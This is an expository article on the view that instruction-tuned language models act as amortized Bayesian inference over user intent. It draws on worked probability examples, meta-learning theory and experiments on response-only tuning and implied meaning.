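# Instruction-tuned language models as amortized Bayesian inference over user intent

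## What instruction tuning, Bayesian inference and amortization are

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Instruction tuning turns such a network into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Users rarely state everything they want, so a good answer depends partly on guessing their intent, or what they want done. One account holds that instruction tuning leads the network to answer roughly as if it had inferred this intent with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. This inference would be *amortized*, meaning that the work is done in advance during training and the network does not carry out the Bayesian calculation when a request arrives.

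### From predicting text to following instructions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a large body of text, much of it from the web. The models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an openly documented family, were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. An instruction-tuned model would reply that the capital is Paris. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attributes this problem to the training objective, because predicting the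 next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Instruction tuning keeps the prediction task but changes the data. Each training example consists of a prompt and a response, with special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded response more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the step as training on prompt-response pairs with the next-token loss. This loss, also called the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded response. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers can apply the loss to both the instruction and the response or to the response alone, as *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) points out. If they apply it to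 the response alone, the network learns only how probable each response is given the request, and the Bayesian account describes this conditional distribution.

The number of training examples has grown. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from contractors. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million examples, most of them machine-written, and the supervised stage of the Olmo 3 recipe, as followed in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), uses 2.1 million. Further stages now follow supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank the model's outputs, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. Ettinger and colleagues use pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics and code. The argument about Bayesian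 inference depends on the log loss, so it applies to the supervised stage. The later stages optimize other objectives, and the argument doesn't guarantee that its result still holds after them.

Even a model that follows instructions faithfully has to go beyond them, because a request seldom fully specifies what the user wants. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, observe that a complete description of a desired picture might need detail on the scale of its pixels. People sensibly leave most of that detail out, but what they leave out may matter. In their example, a user asks for an image of a family at breakfast, and the grain of the table matters little unless the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), someone at a medical appointment tells a phone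 assistant to "Turn on Do Not Disturb", which may call for an exception for emergency contacts that the user never mentions.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people omit from their requests, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. It compared the first and last versions of each question the researchers rephrased. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. The most common additions were the scope of the question (45% of the 176), a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). Because the sample includes only rephrased questions, it is weak evidence of how often requests in general are incomplete. A study cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. Annotators were given a complete instruction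 to convey through a chat window, and they conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

Models often fill in what a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice and product descriptions, and left some out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the three models they tested, all since superseded, met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. Success on unstated requirements also varied between prompts more than twice as much as success on stated ones. Newer systems still fill gaps. When Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions, three research agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4, often proceeded without asking, and their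 answers served the original question less well. The team suggests that the agents fell back on a prior learned in training.

They use "prior" loosely there to mean whatever the weights contribute when the request leaves something unspecified. Filling that gap counts as inference about the user only if the model's guess changes with the wording of the request, and by the right amount. A model that opens every answer with a summary, whatever anyone types, only has a useful default.

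### Bayes' rule and "Make this shorter"

Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose a user pastes in a document with some passages marked and types "Make this shorter", and there are only three possible intents: to have the text cut to half its length (A), to get a one-sentence summary (B), or to have only the marked passages deleted (C). The numbers below are made up.

Among users in this situation, 60% want A, 38% want B and 2% want C. These shares are the *priors*, the probability of each intent before anyone has read the request. The *likelihood* is the probability of this particular wording if the user has a given intent. Half of those who want A would type exactly these words, and so would half of those who want C. For B the figure is one fifth, since most people who want a summary would ask for a summary. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of each intent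 once the request is known. With $z$ for the intent and $x$ for the request,

$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(x \mid z')\,P(z')}$$

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood. The denominator is the sum of these products over all the intents, here 0.386, which makes the posteriors sum to one.

| Intent | Prior | Likelihood of the wording | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
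| A: cut to half length | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.777 |
| B: one-sentence summary | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.197 |
| C: delete only the marked passages | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The wording is 2.5 times as probable under A as under B, so the odds of A over B rise from about 1.6 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1. It is equally probable under A and C, so A remains thirty times as probable as C. The probability of C rises from 0.020 to 0.026 only because the probability of B falls. If a user wants C and types only these three words, an assistant that follows Bayes' rule will usually infer the wrong intent.

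Each intent also defines a probability distribution over responses. Averaging these distributions, weighted by the posterior probability of each intent, gives the *posterior predictive distribution*. An assistant that sampled its replies from this distribution would halve the text about 78% of the time, write a single sentence about 20% of the time, and delete the marked passages 2 or 3% of the time.

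### Calculating the posterior, or learning to produce it

A programmer could build the table above into a system directly by listing the intents, giving each a prior, modeling how users phrase things, and applying the formula to every request. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight-booking assistant built this way. Instead of three intents, it considers lists of eight numbers that represent how much the user likes or dislikes features such as carrier and price. Each number takes one of five values, so there are 390,625 possible lists. The likelihood comes from a model of a speaker who chooses words partly to pick out a flight and partly to describe a preference. If the user says "the JetBlue flight" about a flight that is also expensive, the system treats this wording as evidence that the airline matters more to the user than the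 price. The prior starts out uniform. To approximate the posterior, the program draws many candidate lists and weights each by how well it explains the sentence (importance sampling), then uses the result as the prior for the next round.

Lin and colleagues tested the inferred preferences on random sets of three new flights. The preferences identified the user's true favourite 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that considered only which flight the user meant and 57.8% for one that treated the sentence purely as a description of preferences. Chance would be about 33%. The gain over the description-only version is small but statistically significant. More importantly here, the model's assumptions are all explicit. Its prior is uniform, which was correct in this test because Lin and colleagues drew the preferences uniformly. For real travellers they propose a more natural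 prior, in which people tend to like cheaper flights, and using it would require changing only one component. But somebody had to choose the model's eight features beforehand, and it can't represent a traveller's preference about a ninth. Nobody has a comparable list for everything people ask of a general assistant.

The amortized approach does the inference work before any request comes in. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used the term "amortized inference" for settings where people and robots face many similar problems and can shift part of the work into shared precomputation. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) brought the idea into psychology, contrasting it with "memoryless" algorithms, which repeat the same work when given the same question again. Participants in its experiments judged which officers in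 a chain of command had defected. When an easy question came before a harder one that contained it, participants answered the harder one faster, and their first answers weakly predicted their second (a correlation of 0.28). Both effects disappeared when the order was reversed. The participants were reusing a stored answer. In machine learning, the term has come to mean training a model to approximate a distribution of interest, as defined in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023).

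The simplest method of Stuhlmüller and colleagues needs only counting. In the running example, we simulate 100,000 users in the stated proportions. Of the 60,000 who want A, 30,000 type "Make this shorter", as do 7,600 of the 38,000 who want B and 1,000 of the 2,000 who want C. We keep only the 38,600 users who typed those words, and 30,000 of them, or 77.7%, want A. This is the posterior from the table. We don't need to multiply the prior by the likelihood because the sample already reflects both in how many users want A, B or C and what they type.

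Counting fails once users can phrase a request any way they like, because most wordings appear once or never. A neural network replaces the table of counts and applies what it has learned from one wording to similar ones. This sharing also introduces error on unusual requests, called the amortization gap. Instruction data contain only requests and responses, without the column of user intents that the simulation had, so the formal argument has to show that the log loss on responses is enough without those labels.

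Amortization makes inference faster. Standard sampling methods start afresh with each new input and, as Hu and colleagues note, may be prohibitively slow, whereas a trained network needs one pass per token of its answer. Models that write out a chain of reasoning first, such as Olmo 3 Think, may still do part of the inference separately for each input, so the account best fits models that answer directly. Amortization also removes the need to write down a probabilistic model. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that the builders of an explicit system normally have to specify both the probabilities and the inference procedure. Training on many sampled tasks can instead produce a system that behaves "as if" it had a probabilistic model.

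The same convenience makes such a system hard to correct. In an explicit program, the 0.02 for intent C is a number in a file, and an office where everybody marks passages for deletion could raise it in a minute. A network doesn't store that number separately. Its effect is spread over weights that also encode how people phrase things and how to shorten a text, so changing it means retraining or adding evidence to the prompt. The system also loses explicit checking. Stuhlmüller and colleagues knew their learned shortcuts were fast but possibly biased, so they used them only to propose answers, which a second step accepted or rejected using the original model. A language model that answers directly has neither this second step nor an original model of its users to check against.

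The claim examined here is that training on many instruction-response pairs teaches a network to respond approximately as if it had used Bayes' rule to weight each possible intent by how common it is among users and how well it explains the wording. The network would produce these responses in a single pass, without a list of intents or an explicit model of the user.

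## The argument from prediction error to inference about intent

The argument assumes that each training pair starts with a user's intent $z$. The intent shapes the wording of a request $x$, and someone writes a response $y$ that suits both the intent and the request. The dataset includes $x$ and $y$ but not $z$, so the intent is a *latent variable*, a quantity that shaped the data without appearing in it. Expected loss is still lowest when the network predicts the responses that Bayes' rule would predict.

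### Why the best predictor averages over intents

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network gives to a response $y$ given an instruction $x$, and let $P$ denote the true probabilities in the process that produced the data. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the objective as predicting each token of the response from the instruction and the earlier response tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so the token losses add up to the log loss of the response, and we can reason about whole responses.

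Take a single request $x$ and average the loss over all the responses that might accompany it:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big] = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log P(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y P(y \mid x)\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum after the equals sign is the entropy of the responses, which measures how varied they are and which training can't change. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $P$, which is never negative and equals zero only if $q$ and $P$ agree on every response. The same holds for every other request, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss is $q^*(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$.

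Intent enters through the law of total probability:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x), \qquad P(z \mid x) \propto P(x \mid z)\,P(z)$$

The factor $P(z \mid x)$ is the posterior, and the whole sum is the posterior predictive distribution. So a network that reaches the minimum makes the same predictions as a program that lists the intents, applies Bayes' rule and averages over the posterior.

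In the "Make this shorter" example, suppose that intent A always leads to a text of half the length, B to a single sentence, and C to a deletion of the marked passages. Of the 38,600 simulated users who typed those words, 30,000 receive a half-length text, 7,600 a single sentence and 1,000 a deletion. If we now delete the column of intents, the counts of responses are still there, in the same proportions as the posterior. A network that matches them has the lowest average loss on this request:

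| Half-length text | Single sentence | Deletion | How the predictor chose its numbers | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.777 | 0.197 | 0.026 | Posterior | 0.611 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | Prior, ignoring the wording | 0.689 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Near certainty about the likeliest intent | 1.042 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | No information | 1.099 |

The near-certain predictor favors the right response for 78% of these users, but it still does worse than the prior because it incurs a loss of 4.6 on each of the other 22%. The log loss therefore rewards a network for assigning the right probabilities to the less likely intents.

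The same formula applies within a response. Once a reply has begun with "In one sentence," the ideal predictor puts nearly all its weight on B when it predicts the next word. A reply sampled one token at a time therefore tends to follow one intent to the end instead of mixing a shortened text with a summary.

Training can recover the posterior over intents only to the extent that different intents lead to different responses. Some of the users who want A may be preparing a printed leaflet and others a web page. If both groups get the same half-length text, the network can't lower its loss by telling them apart.

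*A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2023) applies a similar mixture to instructions. It assumes an unknown intention behind each instruction and treats the model as responding in two steps. The model first selects an intention, with a probability that depends on the intention behind the prompt, and then produces text that matches its selection. On this theory, instruction tuning works well because changing one such probability improves the response to every instruction with the same intention. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to adjust these probabilities without also changing the text that the model produces for each intention, because the intentions are unknown.

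### The theory of meta-learning

The general result comes from research on *meta-learning*, or training a network on many tasks so that it learns to infer a new one from little evidence. Ortega and colleagues explain the result for sequences. In the simplest case, a program picks a coin with a random bias, tosses it several times, and has the network predict each toss from the previous ones. The program then repeats this with another coin. The loss depends only on the tosses, not the bias, so the network can't do well by learning about any one coin. When the loss is at its minimum, the network's prediction for the next toss is the average over all possible biases, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the tosses so far. After training, the network adapts its predictions to each new coin without changing its weights.

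As in the simulation of users, the samples already reflect Bayes' rule. Coins biased towards heads are overrepresented in the right proportion among the sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, so the next toss in those sequences is a sample from the posterior predictive distribution. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". Fitting a network to them turns an inference problem into a curve-fitting problem.

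If all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, and $n$ of the first $t$ tosses came up heads, the exact probability of heads on the next toss is $(n+1)/(t+2)$. A predictor therefore needs to store only the counts of heads and tails, not the order of the tosses. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, the states formed a lattice much like the one for the counts of heads and tails, though this was a visual comparison for a single task.

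Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made the comparison quantitative. They chose 14 tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks, in which the network forecast coin tosses, three-way categories or continuous quantities. Four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out at unknown rates and must balance trying each lever against using the better one. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used new parameters that were hidden from the network. They trained recurrent networks to minimize log loss on the prediction tasks and maximize reward on the bandit tasks. They repeated the training ten times for each task and evaluated the results over 500 episodes.

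To compare behaviour, the team summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones over each episode. On the bandits it compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. By these measures the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. Networks with different random initial weights also converged on the Bayesian solution during training. In example episodes they kept tracking it for 30 steps, ten more than they had trained on.

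The team also compared what the two kinds of agent kept in memory. It fed both the same observations, then trained a separate small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. If a translated memory makes the receiving agent produce the right output, the receiving agent can *simulate* the original one. The Bayesian agents simulated the trained networks well. The trained networks sometimes simulated the Bayesian agents inaccurately, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, a Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different states.

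These results are good evidence that log-loss training can produce Bayesian predictions when the task is small and the network has enough capacity. Capacity mattered in the experiments. Performance fell sharply when the team replaced the recurrent memory with a short window of recent observations, and on some tasks a longer window didn't fully restore it. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex domains the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it.

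### Prior-data fitted networks

Some researchers now use this effect deliberately. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which make predictions from a dataset supplied as input. The designer first chooses a prior over the kinds of dataset that might occur and writes a program to sample from it. Each training step draws a synthetic dataset $D$, holds out one of its examples, and has the network predict the held-out output $y$ from the corresponding input $x$ and the rest of the data. Training minimizes

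$$\mathbb{E}_{(D,x,y)}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big]$$

After training, the user supplies a real dataset, and the network returns an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single forward pass. The method works for any prior the designer can sample from, even when the exact calculation is infeasible. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists applications to tabular data, causal inference and Bayesian optimization, a method of choosing which experiment to run next.

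Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) note in *Everything Is Prediction* that the minimizer of such a network's loss is provably equal to the posterior predictive distribution, but that a network trained to finite precision on a finite number of samples only approximates it. They consider real language models approximate too, and treat the models' agreement with Bayes' rule as a hypothesis to test.

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as a prior-data fitted network, but its data are less favourable. The designer of a prior-data fitted network chooses the prior and can generate new datasets indefinitely. In instruction tuning, the prior is whatever mix of intents the dataset's compilers collected, and the number of pairs is fixed. Most wordings occur once, with one recorded response, so a network can minimize the training loss on those pairs by memorizing each response and giving it a probability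 of one. The derivation concerns the expected loss on new pairs, where memorization does badly. To approach the minimum of that expected loss, a network has to apply what it learns from one wording, such as "Cut this down", to similar ones, such as "Make this shorter".

### How much evidence a request provides

In the coin tasks, the network receives up to 20 observations from the same hidden source, and its predictions improve as they accumulate. An instruction pair often supplies only one request per intent. The theory still covers this case. Ortega and colleagues note that the same training turns inference into regression in "one-shot" settings, where there is no sequence to remember. The minimizer is still the posterior predictive distribution. But one short request may leave a lot of uncertainty even in a correct posterior, and more training won't remove it.

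A predictor that averages over possible sources has a higher expected loss than one that knows the true source. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) shows that the expected total difference is at most the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the true source, however long the sequence. Suppose that a user types "Make this shorter" and wants only the marked passages deleted. After reading the request, the ideal predictor gives this intent a probability of 0.026, so its loss on the correct response is about 3.65. If the user wanted the same edit to 20 documents, and the predictor could read each finished one before the next, the total loss would still be about 3.65, an average of 0.18 per document rather than 3.65 for a single document.

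Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, reach a related result for transformers that predict a number after reading several worked examples. They split the error into a part that arises because the network differs from the Bayesian predictor and a part that even the Bayesian predictor would have. More training data reduces the first part. More worked examples in the prompt reduce the second, and uncertainty about which type of task the prompt contains vanishes exponentially fast as their number grows. Their theory uses squared error and a simplified form of attention, so it doesn't transfer directly to instruction tuning, but it suggests how much an assistant loses when a request comes without examples.

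The contrast with coin tossing is weaker for long requests, because every word is evidence about intent and a two-paragraph brief may leave only one plausible reading. Later turns of a conversation add more evidence. The contrast matters most for requests like "Make this shorter", which provide so little evidence that the prior largely determines the answer. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Lampinen and colleagues that any setting in which context reduces prediction loss, including instruction following, is a form of in-context learning.

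### What else has to be true

The derivation identifies the lowest point of a loss function. Six further premises connect it to the behaviour of an actual assistant.

The argument requires that the instruction pairs teach the model to infer intent. But pretraining also minimizes log loss, on far more text, and *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) argues that a model can learn during pretraining to infer a hidden concept from its prompt. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that training on responses alone, without instructions, also produces instruction following. Given these results, the pairs may mainly adjust an ability that the base model already had.

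The trained network also has to come close to the minimum. Genewein and colleagues define the amortization gap as the divergence between the exact Bayesian prediction and the network's own. They trace it to limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimization. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimizer. Researchers can measure the gap for coin flips, but not for open-ended requests, because those have no exact posterior to compare against.

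The argument also assumes that the latent variable is the user's intent. The formula can't establish this, because the law of total probability holds for any latent variable. Suppose every user who typed "Make this shorter" wanted the text halved, but 20% of the people writing responses preferred single sentences and 2 or 3% preferred deletions. The responses would have the same proportions as before, and so would the ideal network's predictions, but the uncertainty would be about the writers' preferences, not the users' intent. Polson and colleagues make the general point that different mechanisms can produce the same predictive distribution.

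The response must also carry information about the intent beyond what is in the request. If the writer of the response knew only the words $x$, then $P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x)$ for every intent. The formula would still be true, but the posterior over what the user wanted would not affect the prediction. The network would learn how writers interpret requests, which is useful only if they interpret them well. This premise seems to me the easiest to overlook, because $z$ can stand for either what a user wanted or what an annotator assumed.

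The argument requires that predicting a response be a good way to choose one. An assistant that samples from the posterior predictive distribution acts on each intent as often as that intent is probable, which is called Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues note that this is optimal for log loss but not for maximizing reward. In the running example, sampling would give about 64% of users what they wanted, whereas always halving the text would satisfy 78%.

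Another problem in longer conversations is that a model trained to predict can treat its own actions as evidence, which Genewein and colleagues call a causal delusion. In the training data, a one-sentence reply by a writer who knew the user's intent indicates that the user wanted one sentence. A pure predictor draws the same inference from a one-sentence reply that it sampled itself, even though that reply is not evidence of what the user wanted.

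Finally, deployment has to resemble training. The prior and the likelihood in the formula are those of the training data, so a network can reproduce them perfectly and still misjudge users who want different things or phrase their requests differently. For inputs outside the training distribution, the network may not even follow Bayes' rule. Genewein and colleagues stress that the theory does not limit how far the network can then depart from the exact predictor.

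### Three meanings of "approximates posterior inference"

The weakest reading is that the network's *outputs* closely approximate those of a Bayesian calculation on requests like those in training. The derivation supports only this reading. A table listing every request with the correct proportions of responses would satisfy it without containing anything that corresponds to an intent.

A stronger reading is that the network's activations contain the same *internal quantities*, namely the probability of each intent or a summary from which those probabilities follow. In the memory comparison by Mikulik and colleagues, however, the states of untrained networks translated into the Bayesian agent's states about as accurately as those of trained networks on many tasks. This is probably because a large random network keeps a distinct trace of nearly every input history, from which a separate decoder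 can compute the counts. Recovering a posterior from activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. For language models, most of the evidence on internal quantities comes from experiments on inferring a user's preferences.

The strongest reading is that the network carries out the same *computation*, combining something like a prior with something like a likelihood. The one-way simulation result does not show this even for coins, because it compares memory states and outputs from step to step, and a network could move between states by operations quite unlike multiplying probabilities.

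The words "as if" limit the claim under examination to matching outputs. The stronger readings matter when conditions change, as in the office where everybody marks passages for deletion. If a network represented how common each intent is separately from how people phrase their requests, a sentence in the prompt about the office's habits might change the first without affecting the second. A network that has only learned which responses go with which wordings could give identical answers on all its training requests and still handle that sentence badly.

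## Whether instruction pairs teach the inference or pretraining already did

If inferring a hidden cause lowers the log loss on instruction pairs, it should lower the loss on web pages too. This suggests a rival account, in which the base model can already infer what a writer wants and tuning mainly leads it to expect an answer after a request.

### Inferring a concept from a document

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a network that recognizes a biography early on will predict the rest better. The paper calls the hidden factor that shapes a whole document its *concept*, which is a latent variable, like intent.

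The paper assumes that a hidden Markov model generates each document. The model moves through hidden states, such as "name" and "nationality", and produces a word at each step. The concept $\theta$ sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. To generate a document, we draw a concept from a prior and run the model with that concept's probabilities. A network that perfectly fits these documents predicts with the posterior predictive distribution, averaging over concepts instead of intents.

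In the paper's main example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". But normal biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every concept. Standard theorems about posteriors converging to the truth don't cover data that fit the model this poorly.

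The paper proves that the inference can succeed anyway. Suppose the prompt contains $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, all generated with the concept $\theta^*$. For any rival concept $\theta$, let

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

The posterior odds of $\theta$ against $\theta^*$ are their prior odds multiplied by $e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the rival's share shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. That happens under the *distinguishability condition*:

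$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up, token by token, how far the rival's predictions diverge from the distribution that produced the example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. If the condition holds for every rival, the network's top prediction becomes the best possible one as $n$ grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because the left side grows with $k$ and the right side doesn't. A rival too similar to $\theta^*$ to meet the condition also makes similar predictions. Under further assumptions, the paper shows that the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

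To test the theory, the paper introduces GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on it became more accurate as the number and length of examples in the prompt increased. On one version of the data, a 16-layer transformer reached 84.7% accuracy with 64 examples of ten tokens each. Extra examples didn't help when the training documents came from only one concept, and training on random transitions between tokens also failed, which suggests that the networks needed a variety of coherent documents. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although a calculation that treated the examples as independent evidence would give the same answer in any order.

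The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training. They could select a concept they had already learned but couldn't learn a new one. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call the ability to select a known concept skill recognition and distinguish it from learning a new skill from the prompt. They add that studies of the Bayesian account use synthetic data or are purely theoretical.

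The theorem also concerns prompts with many examples, but a request like "Make this shorter" usually comes with none. With so little evidence, the inference still depends heavily on the prior odds between concepts, which tuning could change.

### Tuning as a shift in the prior

The GINC paper mentions tuning only briefly, as a way to narrow the mismatch between prompts and pretraining text. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) states the stronger hypothesis that fine-tuning may only reweight the prior over tasks and leave the model's knowledge of each task unchanged.

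Suppose a base model reads a document followed by "Make this shorter". It might give a 3% probability to text in which someone carries out the request, and 97% to other kinds of text, such as a comment thread that continues with another comment. Suppose also that it divides the 3% among half-length text, one-sentence summary and deletion in the same proportions as before, about 78 to 20 to 3. Tuning that raises the 3% to 99% would turn the model into an assistant without changing those proportions. They would still reflect how people on the web use these words, and the people who compiled the instruction pairs would have had no influence on them.

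### Training on responses alone

One way to test whether pretraining already taught the inference is to tune a model on responses without their instructions, which can't teach it which response belongs to which request. Hewitt and colleagues did this with LIMA, a curated set of 1,030 pairs, on two base models of 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and an early OLMo. They also tuned both models on narrow tasks, with a few hundred to a thousand examples of each, and on the complete LIMA pairs for comparison. A language model then judged which of two models answered a test instruction better, with a correction for length, so equally good models would score 50%.

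| Training data | Llama 2: win rate against paired tuning | OLMo: win rate against paired tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Tuning on responses alone nearly matched paired tuning. Some responses begin by restating the request, which might make the mapping easier to learn, but fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses do this. When Hewitt and colleagues removed most of the restatements, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

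One test of whether base models already map instructions to responses is how often they give an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction. The base Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Base models apparently give the matching response more probability than a response to another instruction, but give even more to text that isn't a response.

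This ranking test is much easier than inferring intent, though, because a model can match a tiramisu recipe to a request for tiramisu from the topic alone. The topic doesn't help it choose between a half-length text and a one-sentence summary in response to "Make this shorter", so a high ranking score doesn't show that the base model weighs those two responses correctly.

The results of tuning on narrow tasks are more surprising. A model tuned only on poems could write a passable answer to a question about how US states got their names. The models tuned on math problems also answered most questions normally, but tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as in their training data. They used the full style of a worked solution when the request resembled a math problem. A shift in the prior could produce this pattern. Tuning would make mathematical text more probable in general, but a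 request for a recipe is strong evidence against a math problem and would outweigh the shift. The chess-tuned models fit this explanation less well, since they answered almost everything with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues even got a base model to follow instructions without training it. They multiplied base Llama 2's probability for each next token by a factor set by three handwritten rules, which made ending the response gradually more likely, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 specific words. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. None of the rules depends on the content of the instruction, so any connection between request and answer must have come from the base model.

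At about the same time, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested response tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. Human raters accepted 90% of the answers from response-tuned versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged over three datasets. When the training responses included refusals, the models learned to refuse unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on the same refusals paired with the requests. It is hard to explain how they learned when to refuse without training on any unsafe requests unless the base models could already understand what users were asking for in such requests.

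Tuning on pairs still helped with detailed requests. An and colleagues used 500 instructions from a benchmark that splits each one into separate requirements. The Llama model tuned on pairs met 77% of the requirements, and the response-tuned one met 69%. The figures for the larger Gemma model were 79% and 74%. One instruction called for exam questions, each followed by its keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas, while the model tuned on pairs followed the request exactly.

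These experiments are strong evidence that a model doesn't need instruction pairs to gain a basic grasp of what requests mean. They are weaker evidence about ambiguous requests, which rarely affect general ratings of helpfulness. How much the experiments show also depends on the pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, in which case the base model has already learned from pairs. The developers of the early OLMo had not intentionally included any, so its similar results are more informative.

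### Understanding what a speaker implies

Understanding implied meaning is a closer test of inference about intent. If someone invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies "I have to work", he means no. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 such exchanges. Most models were marked correct if they gave the right answer, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

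Without examples in the prompt, base models did little better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 57.7%, and the best base model in the main comparison scored 61.0%. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models did better, with 72.3% for text-davinci-001 and 81.8% for GPT-4.

The kind of tuning seemed to matter. Flan-T5 and T0 were tuned on many existing language benchmarks rewritten as instructions. Ruis and colleagues credit this approach with better performance on tasks outside the training set, even in smaller models, which is evidence that varied pairs teach something general. Yet Flan-T5 scored only 60.8% on implied meaning and T0 55.6%. Their training data repeat the same instruction for every example in a benchmark, while the more successful models learned from data in which each example has its own. Ruis and colleagues suspect that this greater variety made the difference. Their explanation fits the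 Bayesian argument, because a network can learn how wording depends on intent only from data in which both vary.

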